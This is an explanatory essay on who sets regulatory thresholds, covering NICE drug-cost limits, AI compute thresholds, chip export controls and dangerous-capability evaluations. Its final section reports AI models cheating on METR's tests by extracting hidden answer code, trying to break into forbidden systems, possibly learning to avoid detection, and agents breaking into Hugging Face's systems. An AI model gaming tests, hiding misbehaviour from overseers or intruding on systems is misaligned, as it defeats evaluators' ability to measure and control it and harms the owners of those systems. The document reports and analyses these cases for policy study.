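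The rival advisers can't replace everything the federal committee did. A medical society that recommends a vaccine can't make the federal programme buy it for uninsured children. A family that moves from Oregon to Florida may also get different advice. So far the rivals have mostly agreed with each other, as expected, since they started with the same schedule. Agreeing on a new vaccine with uncertain benefits will be harder.

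### A higher price for a year of healthy life

The British government changed the cost limit that NICE's experts apply to drugs, without dismissing anybody at NICE. NICE measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, or an equivalent combination of longer life and better health. Until 2026, a drug usually had to cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY it added compared with existing treatment. NICE (2025) announced on 1 December 2025 that this range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000.

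Suppose a new drug costs £13,000 more than the present treatment and adds 0.4 of a QALY. Its cost per QALY is

£13,000 / 0.4 = £32,500,

which is above the old upper limit of £30,000 but below the new one of £35,000. NICE's committees also consider other things, such as how severe the disease is and how reliable the trials were, so the limits are not completely rigid.

The change also affects drugs that NICE would have recommended anyway. Under the old upper limit, the manufacturer of a drug that added 0.4 of a QALY could charge up to £12,000 more than the present treatment costs. Now it can charge up to £14,000 more. NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expected the new range to add only three to five. Much of the cost of the change could therefore come from paying more for drugs that the NHS would have bought at a lower price.

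### How the number changed

NICE says no government had changed the standard range since the body began, although ministers had allowed higher limits in special cases, including £100,000 to £300,000 for very rare diseases. Drug companies had complained for years that inflation had eroded the range's value. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that in 2025 they abandoned or paused nearly £2 billion of planned British investment while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported medicines. The higher range was part of the US-UK agreement announced that December.

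In return, British medicines enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years. The UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026) puts these exports at at least £5 billion a year. Britain also promised to raise spending on new medicines from about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of national income over ten years. Pulse reported an estimate that the deal would cost the NHS £3 billion a year.

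Ministers announced the new range before they had the power to impose it. Only NICE's board could change the range, so on 9 December the government opened a consultation on giving the health secretary that power. The following month NICE (2026) said it could not use the new range until it received a direction. The amended regulations took effect on 24 March 2026 and also ended NICE's duty to consult on procedural changes that follow from such a direction. The range changed a week later.

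The consultation drew 203 responses. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), 57 per cent disagreed that the ministers' power should be limited to the standard threshold, but their reasons differed. Many opposed giving ministers any power at all. Among businesses, 62 per cent disagreed with the limit, and those that wanted a broader power hoped it would make Britain more attractive to companies. A larger majority of respondents, 76 per cent, opposed removing NICE's duty to consult. The government went ahead with both changes.

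### Who should choose the price?

The UK government argued in its impact assessment that such an important part of medicines policy should be subject to "democratic control and accountability". How much of a public budget should go to new drugs depends partly on values, and a board of experts has no special right to decide those. NICE's chief executive at the time of the announcement, Samantha Roberts, agreed that an elected government should decide the level of health spending.

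The new arrangement resembles the one between the Chancellor and the Bank of England over inflation. Department of Health and Social Care officials said that NICE would still control its other methods and that ministers could direct it only on matters of public policy. On this view, the government had taken back a decision that should always have been its own.

The limit also depends, though, on a question of fact, which is how much health the same money would produce if spent elsewhere. The NHS buys drugs from a fixed budget, so when it buys one it has to do less of something else. *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%* (Edwards, 2026) cites research from York University suggesting that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce about 618,000 QALYs, around three times as many as the same money spent on treatment. That is roughly £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment.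 If so, the £13,000 in the example could have bought about 0.9 of a QALY from other treatment, more than twice what the new drug provides.

Ministers could avoid this loss by giving the NHS enough extra money to pay for the drugs. The RCGP, the professional body for family doctors, expected the money to come from existing health budgets instead. The government raised the limit to protect an industry that employs more than 50,000 people and to satisfy a trading partner. Estimates of what the NHS gives up are uncertain, but the government was not acting on a better estimate. Its reasons may justify spending public money, but they are not evidence that a QALY costs the NHS more to produce.

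Onoda's theory explains only part of this change. Patient groups had wanted a higher limit, but the decisive pressure came from companies that could invest elsewhere and a foreign government that could impose tariffs. When a company threatens to invest elsewhere, the government knows which jobs are at risk, but it has much more trouble identifying the patients who will wait longer for physiotherapy because a hospital spent more on drugs.

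By April 2026 NICE had recommended two cancer medicines under the new range. According to Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, the industry's trade body estimated in November that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the change. Such an estimate does not count the patients who lose care elsewhere. Campaigners went to court over the agreement. Dearden (2026), in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*, accused the government of making it for the sake of Trump and the drug companies.

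### What each government left standing

The four-part test gives almost the opposite result from a count of formal powers, which would show that NICE lost one and the American vaccine committee lost none.

NICE keeps most of its powers but can no longer choose the standard limit. Its committees judge trial evidence as before, and the NHS still follows their recommendations. NICE is also adopting new public valuations of health states, but only after peer review, and these may change some results. Its critics have responded to consultations and gone to court, and nobody has set up a rival assessor. The risk is that ministers will use the power again. Some companies have already asked them to direct other parts of NICE's method, such as how it discounts future benefits. Edwards reports that Roberts's successor, Jonathan Benger, told the Financial Times that further increases would bring diminishing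 returns.

The American committee kept its formal powers until the court suspended most of its members, but it fails the rest of the test. The government changed how the committee gathered evidence, then bypassed it on the largest decision. Many states rejected its results, and the societies that had worked with it for decades wrote their own schedules. Kennedy had said that new members would restore public confidence. Some people who distrusted the old committee may well have trusted the new one more, but much of the medical profession stopped relying on it to settle the question.

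The two cases differ in more than the method of intervention. American states have their own public health powers, and doctors can follow any schedule they like. A drug company that dislikes NICE has no other national health service in England to sell to, so the lack of a rival assessor is weaker evidence of trust than it seems. The British government also wanted NICE to keep deciding whether to recommend drugs, while Kennedy disagreed with much of what his committee had recommended.

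The damage is also easier to repair in Britain than in the United States. A future British health secretary could restore the old range with a single direction, although the United States might object. In the United States, a new health secretary could appoint seventeen respected vaccine experts in a day, but could not make California repeal its law or the paediatricians give up their schedule.

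## Who sets the compute thresholds for AI, and who can change them?

Politicians and officials, rather than experts, chose the thresholds that determine which AI models face special legal duties, and they kept the power to change them. In Britain, by contrast, NICE controlled the cost limit for drugs, so ministers needed new regulations before they could change it. Most of the AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

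### Counting the operations

An outsider can estimate the training compute of a language model from two facts about it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that it processes in training. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to adjust it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

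6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model trained with an amount of compute between the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and California's threshold of 10²⁶ would face special duties in the European Union but not in California.

Training compute can be estimated well when a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Meta's Llama 3 had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

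Training compute is harder to calculate for other models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the parameters in use and 6 × 10²⁵ for all of them. The smaller figure is correct because unused parameters add no computation. It puts one of the strongest models of its time at a third of the EU threshold.

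The formula leaves out the compute used to train a model further after the main run and to write training text with existing models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count the compute used to write such text, and California's law counts later fine-tuning. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that regulators still needed standard methods for complex models. They also proposed that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to a training run, before it starts.

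### The European line

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by the risk of its uses (Kutterer, 2024, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*). ChatGPT appeared while legislators were negotiating, and they added separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank whose project on the Act was supported by Amazon and Microsoft, among others, criticises the thresholds, which rely on a single measure, as a departure from the 2021 proposal's technology-neutral approach.

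EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in December 2023. The Commission said then that it captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The White House had chosen 10²⁶ for a similar purpose a few weeks earlier. Neither text contains a calculation that leads to its number. In this respect the thresholds resemble the Basel Committee's 8 per cent capital ratio.

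Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether it is.

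The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the size of the model and its training data, test results and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. According to Commission guidance, autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. A much lower threshold, 10²³, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research institute Epoch AI had in 2025 identified at least 201 models that used that much compute and another 126 that might have.

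Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the text, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. As with the American base closures, the proposal takes effect by default, but here the Commission, not an independent panel, writes it.

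### An adviser without a vote

The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission appointed 60 of them in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than three can be nationals of the same country. Most work in universities. The law requires them to be independent of AI developers and forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

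The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, on how to classify and evaluate models. It can also issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category despite being below the threshold. The Commission may then investigate or designate the model, but doesn't have to. If the panel needs documents from a company, it must ask the Commission to request them.

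Article 51 does not require the Commission to consult the scientific panel before changing the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission both sets the threshold and decides each case, so the panel lacks even the role of the Bank of England's rate-setters, who apply an inflation target chosen by the government.

MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in July 2025 that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But there was no panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

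### Should the line go up or down?

By 2025 hardly anyone defended keeping the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. According to the legal publisher LexisNexis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Large 2, from the French company Mistral, above it. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now sits on the Scientific Panel, supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Act already lets a developer argue for an exception, so these experts presumably wanted something easier to use.

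Critics who call the threshold outdated can mean that it is too high or too low. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. To cover every model as capable as those above 10²⁵ in December 2023, the EU would need to lower the threshold to about 4.4 × 10²³ by December 2026.

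But the largest training runs have also grown, by a factor of four to five a year up to 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even at a factor of four, they would be 64 times larger after three years. If the EU wants to catch only the handful of leading models, as it did in 2023, the threshold should have risen to about 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Both rates are rough and may have changed since, but the two answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Better measurement would not close that gap, because the answers serve different goals. The first is meant to cover dangerous capabilities however many companies have them, and the second to cover only the few most advanced developers. The Act supports both readings. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold, but it also gives algorithmic improvement as a reason for amendment, which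 suggests lowering it.

The Commission promised to brief national governments on its plans in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter out of its wider simplification of digital law. In February 2026 the Commission's internal list of priorities included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Work on the systemic-risk criteria, which could make the Commission rely less on a single number, was among the lower-priority items.

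Two months later the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although dozens of models were expected to exceed it in the coming months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, saw this as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, but it mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August with the old threshold still in place. The threshold seems to have been the same in early December 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list it among the subjects of the panel's November meeting.

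Delay in updating the threshold makes the rules stricter, because more models cross a fixed line every year. A company that finds this too burdensome can lobby for a higher threshold, while a scientist who thinks DeepSeek-V3 belonged in the category has to persuade the panel to issue an alert and then persuade the Commission to act on it.

### The American lines

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to update these thresholds regularly. Because they rested on an executive order, the next president could revoke them by signing another. President Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office,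 before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent reporting rule.

California had meanwhile tried to write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into law, together with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, which they gave in June 2025.

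Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advised against basing thresholds on training compute alone. They also thought ordinary measures of company size were generally a poor choice, because small firms can build influential models and large firms in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. They wanted the state to have a way to change both the number and the measure, whichever measure it chose.

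The law that Newsom signed that September follows some of this advice. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, the sort of measure the academics had warned about. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

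New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives a new office in the state's financial regulator a role in supervising developers, but apparently leaves changes to the compute threshold to the legislature.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Enforceable since August 2026 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
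| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce, while it lasted |
| California | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York | 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 2027 | Legislature |

None of these arrangements lets an expert body set the threshold. Legislatures move slowly, so the state thresholds are harder for politicians to overturn suddenly than Biden's was, but also harder to correct. Congress could still override them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

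### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Regulators base thresholds on training compute because they can measure it and because models trained with more of it can generally do more. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim summarised a year of discussions with governments and think tanks about how to use the measure. He and Leonie Koessler then made the fullest case for it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They described compute as an imperfect proxy for risk and wanted regulators to use it only to pick out models for a closer look. Tests and risk assessments would then show what precautions a model needed.

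One practical advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it from the budget before training begins. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after its release. Data-centre operators can also check the compute figure to some extent. Bommasani and colleagues found that these differences in timing limit what a government can require. If a company learns that it has crossed a threshold only after releasing a model, for example, it is too late to change how it chose the training data.

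Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued against fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Small models regularly outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She wanted governments that insist on thresholds to adjust them as the field changes and to make them part of a broader index of risk.

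The two sides are closer than they sound, since both reject relying on a fixed number alone. They disagree mainly about how well compute works as a first filter, which depends on what happens to a model the filter catches. If a developer only has to send a notice and run some tests, a false alarm does little harm, and the threshold can be low enough to miss few dangerous models. If crossing the threshold brings expensive duties, companies will fight for a higher one, and the filter will miss more dangerous models. The EU's rules are between these two cases. Developers above the threshold start with notification and testing, but they must also meet security requirements whatever the tests show.

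Later developments have strengthened Hooker's argument. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, to get similar abilities with far less training. Fine-tuning a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original compute. A company could therefore change a model's behaviour considerably and stay far below that threshold.

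Developers are also spending more compute on inference, the stage after training when a model answers questions. A model can work through a problem in many more steps, or produce a hundred answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer and make repeated attempts. The second model would be below both the EU and California thresholds. The same paper found that every existing regime bases its duties on training compute and none on inference.

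*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. If both weights are 1, a model that used 10²⁶ FLOP in training and uses 10¹⁴ to answer a question scores 40 (26 + 14). A model that used 10²⁴ in training and uses 10¹⁶ per question also scores 40 (24 + 16), so a rule based on this sum would treat the two alike.

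The sum is easy to calculate but hard to turn into law. Somebody has to choose how much weight each part gets, and a different choice would rank the models differently. A developer finishes training once, but each customer decides how long the model runs before answering. If a customer multiplies that time by a hundred, the score rises by two points with no change to the model. A regulator would have to decide whether the developer is responsible for the most compute that anyone might use, which may have no limit if anyone can download the model.

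Critics have shown that training compute misses some risky models, but not yet that another measure works as well before a model exists. This supports the role Heim and Koessler gave compute, but it also makes a strong case against letting a model escape scrutiny merely because it falls below the threshold. The obvious complement is a test of what a model can do, which requires agreement about which tests to trust. Food regulators could at least start from a JECFA report, but Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process by which AI researchers form a consensus on policy questions and proposed that NeurIPS, their largest conference, organise one.

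### Chips and the Commerce Department

The US government has made much more use of numerical thresholds for hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It consults other departments and has technical advisory committees drawn largely from industry, but no independent panel recommends thresholds or publishes assessments of them. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

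The bureau's main measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training AI, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

In October 2022 the bureau began requiring a licence to sell China chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the processing speed but cut the data rate, so it could sell the new chips to China without a licence. A year later the bureau dropped the data-rate condition and added a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip. A data-centre chip could now need a licence if it scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre was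 high enough. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold.

The H20 is therefore 1.3 per cent below the threshold and has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model can produce text. As companies used more of their compute to answer questions (inference), a rule aimed mainly at training let through a chip well suited to that work.

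### Fifty thousand chips for each country

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licensing rules for AI chips to the whole world and divided most countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips nearly freely, while China, Russia and others under arms embargoes remained shut out. Each country in the middle group was allocated 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards this allocation, and governments that signed agreements with Washington could double it. Approved companies could build more under separate limits.

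The standard cap was the same for India as for Malta. Like any rule that gives every claimant the same amount, it favoured the smallest. Officials could have based the cap on population or existing demand instead, and there was no engineering reason to prefer one basis over another. The rule also split the EU, treating ten members as close allies and placing the other seventeen under the cap. The European Commission objected that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

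The allocation never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It complained that the rule burdened American companies and downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Bilateral deals took the rule's place. In November the Commerce Department authorised two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. That is more processing power than the rule's standard cap would have allowed either country over three years.

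### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although the published threshold had not changed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July, after its chief executive met Trump, the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Chinese officials questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

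On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Commerce Department issued the technical rule in January 2026. Exporters would still need a licence, but for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 scores about 15,800 and has a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, scores about 36,000. The new limits therefore covered the H200, which the president had already decided to sell, and excluded the more powerful B200.

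The rule also capped a company's shipments of a chip to China at half the quantity it sold in the United States. The department did not show why half was safer than a third or two-thirds.

Governments have good reasons to keep export controls under political direction. The chips affect military power, some of the evidence is secret, and the president can trade a licence for something he wants from China. An independent panel could not have made that bargain and might have obstructed it. But without a published expert estimate, outsiders can't tell whether officials changed the limit because the danger had changed or because the terms of a deal were attractive. Some members of Congress wanted a check on the president, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales, as it can with major arms exports.

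## Can experts agree on which test results make an AI model too dangerous?

A threshold based on training compute can at best identify AI models that deserve a closer look. Someone then has to test what those models can do and decide what level of ability is too dangerous. An evaluation threshold is a test result, or a judged level of ability, at which a developer or regulator must act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release.

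Getting from a test to a decision takes six steps. Somebody has to choose a harm, choose a task to represent it, run the model on the task, score the result, set the level that counts as dangerous, and decide what happens when a model reaches it. In one recent case, the scoring rule alone changed the result by a factor of more than twenty, even though running and scoring look like pure measurement.

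### What to test for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the ChatGPT developer's own rules for dangerous models. It covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI tracks three abilities that meet these conditions: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It decided that persuasion, including political manipulation, did not qualify.

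In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object that developers concentrate on catastrophic misuse and neglect slower harms, such as large-scale discrimination and the decay of democratic norms. No test can settle this disagreement, because it is about which harms should be tested for. Requiring a risk to be measurable is also a choice. It keeps the framework practical but excludes serious harms that nobody knows how to test for.

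Testers cannot ask people to build real weapons, so they use indirect tests. OpenAI's biological tests include questions written by specialists about the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release. Good answers show that a model can provide the relevant information, but testers still have to infer that it would help someone who lacks that knowledge.

Testers have to decide how much effort to put into a test. OpenAI tries to imitate a determined attacker by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses and giving it the best available tools. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since somebody may later get more out of the same model. How long testers should keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

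### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It counts length in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

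| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard those attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule can be defended. An employer would count a stolen answer as a failure, because the model has not done the task. Someone worried about cyberattacks might count it as a success, because breaking into a test system takes the kind of skill they fear. Discarding these attempts avoids the argument but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most. If a regulator had set the danger level at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would have been below it with stolen answers counted as failures, and above it with them counted as successes or discarded.

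METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Instead, it used other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its best rivals and had not reached OpenAI's highest level for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but it was an expert judgement rather than a direct measurement.

METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, they might have learned to avoid detection. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its next major model, never tried to break into forbidden systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had tried 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI presented this as evidence of better behaviour. It probably is, but a test score alone cannot rule out METR's other explanation, that the model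 has learned to avoid detection.

### Novices in a laboratory

Most biological tests put questions to a model, but the worry is about what a person could do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 volunteers with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a stocked laboratory. The volunteers had to work out for themselves how to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models with the safety filters off.

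Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (69 against 55 per cent), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

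The trial can reassure readers who expected AI to turn novices into virologists, because it makes a threefold improvement unlikely and volunteers in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But it was too small for its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

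OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Experts could accept every number in the paper and still disagree about whether the help was meaningful. If one expert thinks help is meaningful when it doubles the chance of success, the trial is inconclusive, because 2 falls inside the interval. An expert who requires a tripling can be fairly confident that these models fell short. A third might think any increase of more than 10% is too much when the result might be a pandemic, and the best estimate is already well above that.

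It is also unclear whether the trial's result overstates or understates the risk. The volunteers did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so real novices would face more obstacles. But the volunteers had only four hours' training in using AI, and the models date from mid-2025; better ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as an estimate of the worst case.

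### How OpenAI reaches a verdict

Developers set most of the levels that matter today. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each of its three risk areas. A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical must have them even during development. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. The results go to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders, which considers all the evidence and recommends what to do. Top management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees management's decisions.

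No test score therefore binds OpenAI to anything. That is defensible, given what happened to METR's estimates, but it makes OpenAI's danger levels hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' rules against a checklist. One framework, which seems to be OpenAI's based on the categories described, got zero for consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. The reviewers also wanted its danger levels tied directly to particular tests.

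OpenAI can also rewrite the rules, as it did in April 2025. Before then, it had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new rules let it release more dangerous models if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Safety experts were split on the change, and some praised the clearer categories. The rules also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI announces the change, stays stricter than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

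### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cyberattacks. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent.

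On 1 September OpenAI went further, declaring in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and describing some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

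These are strong results, but the number of systems that counts as "many" is a convention. The published examples from the expert trials are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and a different panel could reasonably have declared the level reached on 7 August or waited for a third system.

Deciding what to do about a test result also took more judgment than the written rule suggested. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after agents running one of its other models broke into the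 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August.

When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it also judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other defences in case the model did not refuse, and it restricted the most advanced cyber uses to selected testers. The company itself decided whether these measures "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and it released the model two days after the announcement, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

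Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, handled a similar doubt differently in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stricter protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it released the model with the stricter protections.

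If developers act whenever they cannot rule out a danger, they act at a lower probability of danger, and disputes over test results matter less. This approach is easiest when the protections are affordable. Anthropic, for example, could add security and filters and still sell its model. A company that has to stop development whenever it cannot rule out a danger has a much stronger reason to conclude that the danger has been ruled out.

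### What outsiders have proposed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable. Separately, 27 countries and the EU said they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), published almost a year after the Paris summit, found that nobody had yet published an authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds.

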